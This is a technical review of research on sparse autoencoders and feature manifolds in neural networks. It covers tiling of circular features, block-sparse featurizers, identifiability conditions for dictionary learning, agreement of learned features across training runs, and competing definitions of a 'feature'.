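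Whether one latent per day is a good description depends on whether points between the days mean anything. It is a good description if the days are seven separate directions that happen to be evenly arranged. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed Llama-3.1-8B's output smoothly, which favours a continuous feature. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits the question in the same model with 6,720 prompts that express graded uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

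The most detailed example is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last break, although its input consists of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Replacing only those six dimensions with the values for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

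They explain the curve as a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would take too much space, and placing the counts on a single straight line, which would not keep them distinct enough. A linear readout still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear probe's success is weak evidence that a feature lies along one direction.

In the vision model InceptionV1, individual neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. SAE latents do too, and they cover most of the orientations between those the neurons respond to. Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional subspace that responds to every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the activation's projection onto this subspace traces a closed loop that extends beyond two dimensions. About 59% of the loop's variance is in components that complete one cycle per turn, 18% in components that complete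 two, and 12% in components that complete three. Each of these frequencies needs two dimensions, so it takes six dimensions to capture 89% of the variance produced by changing a single angle. In a control with a plain circle and matched noise, the two-cycle and three-cycle components each held only 0.04% of the variance.

Researchers call curved lines and surfaces like these manifolds. A manifold's own dimension (one for an angle) can be much smaller than the number of directions needed to contain it.

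### How an SAE covers a circle

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly, with two active at a time. Two latents aren't enough, because their values can't be negative. Alternatively, an SAE can space many latents evenly around the circle and activate only the nearest one, so each latent covers a short arc. The last column adds a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active latent to the error.

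| Latents | Active at a time | Mean squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

At this λ, six tiles have a lower loss than the exact code. Adding more tiles keeps lowering the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, and nothing about the circle makes 24 or 48 the right number. Description length doesn't determine the number either, because it depends on how much error is tolerated. Each doubling of the tiles adds one bit to the description of which tile is active and divides the error by about four, the same tradeoff as on Shannon's rate-distortion curve for a Gaussian variable. A tolerance of 0.05 would require eight tiles, and a tolerance of 0.006 would require 24.

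Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, *capture*. Tiling can take the form of *shattering*, in which the latents divide the manifold with almost no overlap, or *dilution*, in which many overlapping latents are active and no small group is enough. When they trained TopK SAEs on sums of known synthetic manifolds, capture was best at an L0 of about 4. A lower L0 led to shattering and a higher one to dilution, so L0 affects how an SAE represents a manifold as well as how accurately it does so.

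Five SAE designs, trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256, all diluted the manifolds, meaning that they used many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade. Someone inspecting one of these latents would see a narrow, slightly odd detector and could easily miss that it was part of a timeline.

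The tiles can also be fairly orderly. Gurnee and colleagues studied the character count using a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They found ten latents that each fired over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, with about two active at a time. These ten reproduced the 150-point curve well, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of other sizes contained the same family, although some of its latents split according to the line width. Gurnee and colleagues regard the discrete latents and the curve as two valid descriptions, but write that the latents impose a "complexity tax" because they break one object into many interacting pieces.

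Researchers can sometimes reassemble the pieces after training. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fired. This recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Engels and colleagues had found their circles using similarity between decoder directions, but this measure failed to separate the three manifolds on which Bhalla and colleagues compared methods. Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

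### Does tiling use up the dictionary?

If tiling always lowers the loss, a larger dictionary might add tiles to common manifolds and never represent rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath work out when this would happen in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). They assume that the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When β is small, extra tiles keep lowering the loss even after many have been added.

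If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its dictionary size *N*. If β is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about six times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

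Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single synthetic manifolds. A circle could take dozens of latents before the loss levelled off, and some higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which is the compact solution with one latent for each end of each axis. Since real features vary in strength, they consider this the strongest argument that tiling isn't a serious problem in practice.

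However, the result may not hold for every SAE design. The tests used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents fire when their input exceeds a fixed threshold. On a circle of one radius, a threshold selects an arc. If the radius varies, the same threshold selects a wide arc of strong activations and misses weak ones, so a latent can't cover the same narrow arc at every radius. A TopK SAE instead keeps the latents with the largest inputs, and on a single circle centred at zero, doubling an activation doesn't change which latent is nearest. A TopK SAE might therefore keep tiling.

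Measurements on real models don't settle the question. Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly firing frequency falls from common to rare latents in two SAEs for Gemma 2. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In their own model, though, the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because tiling would itself replace common features with rarer latents and flatten the slope. They also checked whether latents point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbours, as they would if they tiled a feature finely. Few did in the Gemma SAEs. Many did in an SAE for InceptionV1, but those latents could be duplicates.

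### Sparsity over blocks

Fel and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Goodfire, change the unit of the dictionary instead. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{g\in S} m_g, \qquad m_g \in \mathcal{M}_g,$$

where *S* is the small set of features present and $\mathcal{M}_g$ is the manifold of feature *g*. They also assume that each manifold lies in a subspace of only *b* dimensions. If every manifold is a straight line, this is the linear representation hypothesis again.

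Their *block-sparse featurizer* groups the dictionary's directions into blocks of *b*. For each activation, it computes a vector of *b* numbers per block, keeps the *k* longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. All the numbers in a kept vector can be nonzero, and they can be negative. The vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and its individual numbers give the position on the manifold. Sparsity limits how many features are present without restricting where each one lies on its manifold.

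This version has a free encoder. In a second version, which Fel and colleagues call Grassmannian, the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, and the directions within a block are perpendicular. A third version replaces the fixed *k* with a penalty on the blocks' lengths.

Identifying the active blocks also takes fewer bits than identifying separate latents. Suppose 16 of 8,192 features are active and each needs three directions. Identifying the 16 active blocks takes log₂ C(8192, 16) ≈ 164 bits. If an SAE used the same directions as separate latents, identifying the 48 active ones out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits, because its code also allows for every combination that mixes parts of different features. Both codes must also include the 48 coefficient values.

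The saving is smaller against an SAE that tiles each feature. With 24 tiles per feature, identifying the 16 active latents out of 196,608 takes 237 bits, and the SAE code sends only 16 values. A tile's index already gives a rough position, whereas the block code has to send the position as numbers. Which code is shorter overall depends on how precise the position has to be.

### Synthetic manifolds and DINOv3

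Fel and colleagues first tested the method on data whose features they knew. They placed 128 features, half straight lines and half curved manifolds, in 128 dimensions and summed four at a time. For each feature, they found the block whose firing matched it best and measured how much of the feature's contribution that block reconstructed. The three versions had an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with the true subspaces. A TopK SAE reached 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions.

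This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. The data were constructed as noiseless sums of low-dimensional manifolds, and Fel and colleagues report each method at its best settings from a sweep. For the free-encoder version, those settings included *k* = 4, the true number of active features, which is unknown for a real network.

A comparison of block sizes on DINOv3 used the four-part code described earlier, with the 20% tolerance from the rounding experiment. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest code at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The best block size fell as the dictionary grew, probably because a large dictionary can cover one manifold with several small blocks.

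The advantage over single directions is less clear than this suggests. The comparison fixes the number of blocks and how many are active, so a featurizer with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with. The code includes the bits for the extra directions and values, but an SAE with an equally large dictionary would be a stronger baseline. For the free-encoder version, the best block size was one (a single direction), two or three, depending on the setting.

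Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks use, using the stable rank, which is 1 if a block's values vary along a single direction and rises to *b* if they vary equally in all *b*. Its average levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. The effective rank, which gives more weight to minor directions, was much higher. For 16-dimensional blocks in the first two versions, it was about 60 to 66% of the maximum, or around ten dimensions. It uses the same entropy formula with which Bereska and colleagues counted features. Most of the variation therefore lies in about three dimensions, but a stricter tolerance would make more of the minor directions worth sending.

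Some individual blocks are still convincing. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around them. The length of one block tracked the amount of light on the object at every sun height, and another block tracked the cast shadow. Both responded to all twelve objects. An SAE would probably need many latents to cover the same range of lighting.

### Blocks that split, and blocks of the wrong size

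Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the synthetic test with the Grassmannian version and found a smaller advantage. With 256 three-dimensional blocks and the correct *k* of 4, the blocks had an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to at most 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's best score fell to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

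The lower score came largely from features that split between two blocks, each covering a nearly perpendicular part of the same manifold. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so all of them could be learned. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when it equalled the number of features. Raising *k* made the splitting worse, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four. Counting blocks therefore doesn't solve the problem of choosing L0, because *k* can still be wrong and there is no way to find the right value from the data.

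Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by preventing blocks with overlapping directions from being active together. On the data with correlated features, the share of manifolds recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

Block size caused a different problem. A three-dimensional block has room for three unrelated straight-line features, and some blocks did merge them. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions under four selection rules, including one that penalized larger blocks more, in the spirit of description length. None of the rules sorted the features into blocks of the right size. They found that a correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but features settled into the wrong blocks early in training and stayed there. For now, researchers have to choose one block size for all features, although the features almost certainly differ in dimension.

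Splitting also occurs in real networks. In DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to switch off quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled objects to guide DINOv3 blocks during training. For object categories left out of the guidance, the best single block detected 66% of the images containing the object, compared with 59% for blocks trained with the same labels but without GGF's special starting point and adaptive weighting. The improvement is modest, and the guidance introduces human categories that the network may not use.

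There is less evidence for language models. Fel and colleagues tested SMixAE and MFA, two multidimensional methods that other researchers had developed for language models, but the test used the synthetic manifolds. SMixAE scored 0.71 and MFA 0.38, and modifications that brought them closer to block sparsity raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.88. Fel and colleagues suspect that fixed blocks would suit language and video poorly, and suggest that hierarchical or time-dependent features would need a different kind of unit.

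## Whether different runs and sizes find the same features

In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests, features split between blocks in some training runs and not in others. Ordinary SAEs have a similar problem because training starts from random values, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. It is harder to claim that the latents are the network's own features if they change with the seed, or if a larger dictionary breaks up the latents of a smaller one. Before anyone trained SAEs on language models, sparse coding researchers worked on a cleaner version of this problem, asking when sparse data can have come from only one dictionary.

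### When sparse data fixes its dictionary

Even with a known dictionary, an activation may have more than one code. The standard requirement for a unique code is the spark condition. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) traces it partly to Donoho and Elad (2003). A dictionary satisfies the condition at sparsity *k* if no activation has two different codes with at most *k* active directions each. If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that adds up to zero, so the condition holds exactly when every 2*k* directions are linearly independent.

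The five-direction dictionary from the start of this report fails the condition at *k* = 2, because the activation (3, 8, 0) has two exact codes with two latents each. Any four directions in three dimensions are linearly dependent, so every dictionary with four or more directions fails at *k* = 2. But in 768 dimensions, almost every dictionary satisfies the condition for *k* up to 384.

The dictionary itself can also be unique. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* out of *m* directions that satisfy the spark condition. They prove that *k* + 1 random activations from each possible set of *k* directions are enough to determine the dictionary with probability one. Any *m* directions that reproduce the data with at most *k* active at a time must then match the original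 directions, apart from order and scale.

When *k* = 1, every activation lies on one of *m* lines through the origin. Another dictionary of *m* directions would need one along each line to reconstruct the activations, so its directions must be the original ones. When *k* = 2, activations that combine A and B fill a plane, and those that combine A and C fill another. The two planes meet along A, which fixes A's direction.

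That argument fails if A and B always occur together. Suppose they do, always with similar strengths. Here are two dictionaries for the same three activations.

| Activation | Values for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Values for (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 7, 7 | 5, 5 |
| (10, 11) | 10, 11 | 5, 10 |
| (11, 10) | 11, 10 | 10, 5 |

Both dictionaries have zero error and an L0 of 2. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second, whose values are smaller, whichever pair the network used. An activation of (5, 0) would show which pair it used, because the first dictionary needs only one latent for it and the second would need a negative value, which SAEs don't allow.

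### Conditions that activations probably break

The theorem asks for far more variety than any dataset contains. With 64 of 16,384 latents active, there are roughly 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that far fewer sets are enough if each direction is the only one common to all the sets that contain it. For example, arrange 100 directions in a 10 × 10 grid and let only whole rows or whole columns be active. A row and a column share exactly one direction, so 20 sets are enough instead of 17 trillion. (The proof still asks for over 150 trillion activations from each set. That number is sufficient but probably not necessary.)

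Even this weaker condition fails when one concept implies another. Every bird is an animal, so the sets that contain "bird" all contain "animal" too. A pure "bird" direction and one with some "animal" mixed in then fit the data equally well, as long as the "animal" latent can fire less strongly on birds to compensate. The same freedom allows absorption. Features that need several directions, such as the circle of weekdays, cause a similar problem if those directions are always active together.

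Real activations are also not exact sums of a few directions, or at least no SAE has found such sums. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if the noise is below a certain threshold, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. Above the threshold, a wrong dictionary can fit the data. For example, suppose that features have perpendicular directions of length one and occur one at a time. Replacing two of them with a single direction halfway between would leave an error of length 0.71 on each, so if the tolerance allows errors that large, the data don't rule out the merged direction. SAEs often leave 10–30% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows whether that is below the threshold for a language model.

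Dictionary size also matters, because in the grid example each latent beyond the true 100 can remove the guarantee for one of the true directions. Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that, under similar conditions and with a limit on dictionary size, the dictionary that meets the tolerance with the fewest active directions in total recovers the true one, up to noise. L0 would then not need to be chosen separately, but the tolerance and the size limit still would.

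### Identifiability results for SAEs

Recent work adapts these theorems to SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows when the data determine, up to reordering and rescaling, the smallest set of features that could have produced them, even if the number of features is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery, but for features so sparse that almost every activation contains only one, far below the L0 values of 50 or 200 that researchers use for language models.

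Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. If the encoder recovers each code from the activation built from it, the dictionary satisfies the spark condition. Any two such SAEs must then learn the same dictionary if they have zero reconstruction error and the data is varied enough. In a test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, the average cosine between true directions and matched latents was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

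*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same inputs, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. To rule this out approximately, the paper requires latents that fire on any two inputs to be close to perpendicular. Each latent must also fire alongside varied sets of other latents, and its values must vary. If two SAEs meet these conditions, their dictionaries and codes become identical as reconstruction error approaches zero.

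These conditions concern the SAE's latents, not the network's features. Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features, but different runs could also learn the same wrong dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE to fit the theory. They allowed negative values, penalized overlapping directions and used an encoder that refines its code in five steps. The synthetic data had 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from Pythia-160M.

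| Measure | Synthetic, TopK | Synthetic, modified | Pythia, TopK | Pythia, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.447 | 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
| Average cosine of matched directions | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Overlap of active latents | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The last row is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. On synthetic data, the changes removed almost all the differences between runs. On Pythia, they lowered the error but made the runs agree slightly less. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining barrier is mainly optimization, since the encoder is expressive enough. That may be right, but an error of 0.148 is also far from the near-zero error the theorem needs, and language may not have the variety the theorem assumes. Allowing negative values without the other two changes made the runs on Pythia agree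 more, raising the average cosine to 0.87 and the overlap of active latents to 0.63, with an error of 0.177.

### Larger dictionaries: stitching and meta-SAEs

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find *canonical units*, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested completeness and indivisibility by comparing SAEs of different sizes. The team trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

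Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it *novel*. If adding it increases the error, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a *reconstruction latent*, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

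Testing every combination would take too long, so latents in the larger SAE were classified by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. On GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added to the smaller SAE, and these were counted as novel. The second-smallest SAE had 657 novel latents out of 1,536 when compared with the smallest. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice the increase in the larger SAE's error.

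Leask and colleagues then moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it on average. Both reduced the error on average. Larger dictionaries therefore add missing information and also represent the information smaller ones already captured more sparsely.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggested that these reconstruction latents were combinations, like a "blue square" latent that replaces "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents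 for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The decompositions carry information about the latents. A language model given descriptions of the active meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest counterparts from such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

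This is good evidence that large SAEs contain related latents with shared components, but weaker evidence that the latents aren't basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what is specific to Einstein may lie in the remaining 45%. If a network stores related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, a meta-SAE would find the shared components even if the network had a separate feature for Einstein.

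The stitching result shows that the small dictionaries were incomplete, but some larger dictionary could still be complete. The comparison also kept L0 between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. If L0 was too low for the larger dictionaries, that could have caused some of the combinations, rather than dictionary size.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task, but acknowledge that their methods don't predict which size that will be.

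Song and colleagues tested how dictionary size affects agreement between runs, using synthetic data whose true features are known. When they trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 between features and their matched latents, but only 0.77 between the latents of two runs. With more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature well, and each run ends up with a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. Disagreement between runs can therefore mean that the dictionary is too large or too small, and we can't tell which from the agreement score alone.

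### Same data, different seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes training as robust across two seeds, but Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between seeds in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting values differed.

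They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

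Latents found in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but some had very accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Training a single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that would appear with another seed.

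Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption can't be the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training and lower L0 make absorption worse but improved agreement. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain the earlier reports. They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima, and recommend treating an SAE as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses.

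Song and colleagues' *Position* is partly a reply. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia-160M, chose the settings that made runs agree most, and got an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents. This average isn't directly comparable to the 42%, which is a share above a threshold. There still seems to be a real difference, since about 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionary was half the size, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test.

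Common latents also matched much more closely across runs than rare ones. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.51 for those that fired least often and 0.96 for those that fired most often, so a common pattern in text is much more likely to get the same latent in every run. When a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10, the best-aligned pairs averaged 8.3 and the worst-aligned 1.7.

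### What the unstable latents do

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, which the paper calls stable, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which it calls unstable.

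The unstable latents mattered much less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

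The unstable latents from different runs also pointed into roughly the same region of activation space. The main directions computed from one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learn the same subspace but different directions within it.

They tested the idea on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had ordinary directions and 20 shared a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace can produce the pattern, but not that it does so in GPT-2. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with 80% for stable latents. That is still more than 450 dimensions, whereas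 a plane has two.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automated interpretability scores could remain high. Stability is therefore a useful check on descriptions that merely sound plausible.

However, it doesn't single out an L0. Song and colleagues propose choosing *k* by agreement between runs, because in their synthetic data agreement dropped when *k* was too low or too high. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2.

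| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

For TopK, agreement only fell as *k* rose, so the rule would select the lowest value tried. For JumpReLU, L0 hardly affected agreement. Across designs, the rule would select the L1 penalty, which gave the worst reconstruction. The L1 penalty may be stable partly because it breaks ties like the one in the two-dictionary example, always in favour of smaller values. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, also returns the same directions on every run, but few people would call them the network's features.

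### Does more data help?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with an SAE trained on 500 million, all for the same number of training steps. The table gives the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B that passed Paulo and Belrose's test against the 500-million version.

| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
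|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and single-latent probing scores came close to those of the SAE trained on 500 million activations much earlier in training, in many settings after only 5 million. An SAE can therefore perform well on standard benchmarks long before its individual latents stabilize.

The results don't show how far this improvement would continue. Ghosh and colleagues compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not with different seeds. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 positions, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Independent runs might therefore agree less. A second 500-million run with a different seed would show how much agreement to expect at best.

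Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary if both runs use the same objective, both have enough data, training approaches the best possible loss, and only one dictionary achieves that loss. More data directly helps with only the second condition. In Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that at least one of the other conditions fails.

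### Poor optimization, wrong L0 or real ambiguity

If runs disagree because training gets stuck in local minima, some dictionary should have a lower loss than the ones they find. Optimization can fail badly. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, three of four SAE designs recovered almost nothing even with the correct L0 and dictionary size. The plateau at 8% doesn't rule out local minima, because a run stuck in one stays there however long it trains.

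Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence that single SAE runs on GPT-2 don't miss a much better dictionary. They pooled latents from many runs, built a new SAE from the most repeatable ones and trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but not clearly more. During further training, some of its latents also drifted toward less repeatable directions, possibly because those directions helped reconstruction.

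A wrong L0 is harder to detect by comparing runs. If it were the main cause of disagreement, agreement should peak near the right L0, but on GPT-2 no peak appeared between 32 and 93. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimates of the right L0 for other models were near 200, outside that range. A low L0 could also produce the same wrong latents in every run. The hedging latent that mixed "bird" into "animal" was at the minimum of the loss, so every seed should find the same mixture.

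The cosine test can miss real ambiguity, where several dictionaries are equally good. For example, if we rotate all 24 latents on the circle by half the angle between neighbours, the error and L0 stay the same. Every new latent has a cosine of 0.99 with an old one, so the test would count all 24 as stable, since a threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

A better test would be to swap a group of unstable latents in one SAE with the group that covers the same subspace in another, then retrain only the encoder for those latents. If the groups are equally good, the error and L0 should stay the same in both SAEs. If one run got stuck in a worse solution, the other run's group should perform better on these measures in both. The remaining explanation is that the L0 is wrong, which researchers could check by repeating the test at L0 values from about 30 to 300. If the L0 is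 wrong, the unstable groups should shrink near one particular value, where decoder overlap should also be lowest.

The answer may differ from one group of latents to another. A better optimizer would help where training got stuck, and researchers can change L0 where it is wrong. But if two groups give the same error and L0 at every setting, the activations alone can't determine which directions are right, and researchers would need other evidence, such as how the network's later layers use them.

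## Whether a true feature set exists

Evidence about how later layers use a direction is relevant only if a feature is defined as something that later layers use. Other definitions require other evidence and can imply a different number of features.

### Four definitions and their hard cases

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) explains why the term "feature" needs a restrictive definition. If any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat".

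One restriction is to count only concepts that people recognize. This rules out "cat or car", but Braun and colleagues object that it also rules out anything a network has learned that people don't yet have a concept for. The restriction also admits too many features, because latents trained on a network with random weights can have clear descriptions.

Anthropic suggests that features are the units of the simplest factorization of the activations, a definition that doesn't depend on human concepts. But the untrained network is a problem for this definition too, because its activations still reflect patterns in the text and so have a simplest factorization, even though the network has learned nothing.

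Under a third definition, features are the neurons of a much larger and sparser network that a small network imitates through superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example that causes trouble for this view. Four equally common inputs, A to D, never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. If it fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes two features. More neurons would solve this problem, but the definition doesn't specify how many are enough, and a larger network might still have separate neurons for uppercase and lowercase L.

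Finally, a feature could be a variable that the network's later computation uses. "Cat or car" is then a feature only if some later part of the network responds to either one. This definition is hard to apply to variables with tiny effects. Directions in superposition interfere with each other, so many of them affect the output slightly, and researchers have to decide how small an effect to ignore.

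| A feature is | Does this fix the dictionary size? | Does this fix L0? |
|---|---|---|
| A concept people recognize | No, people can divide concepts as finely as they like | No, for the same reason |
| A unit of the simplest factorization | Yes, given a tolerance, a code and a dataset | Yes, under the same conditions |
| A neuron in a larger, sparser network | Only for a chosen size of the larger network | Only for a chosen size and sparsity |
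| A variable that later computation uses | It sets an upper limit | Only for a chosen smallest effect |

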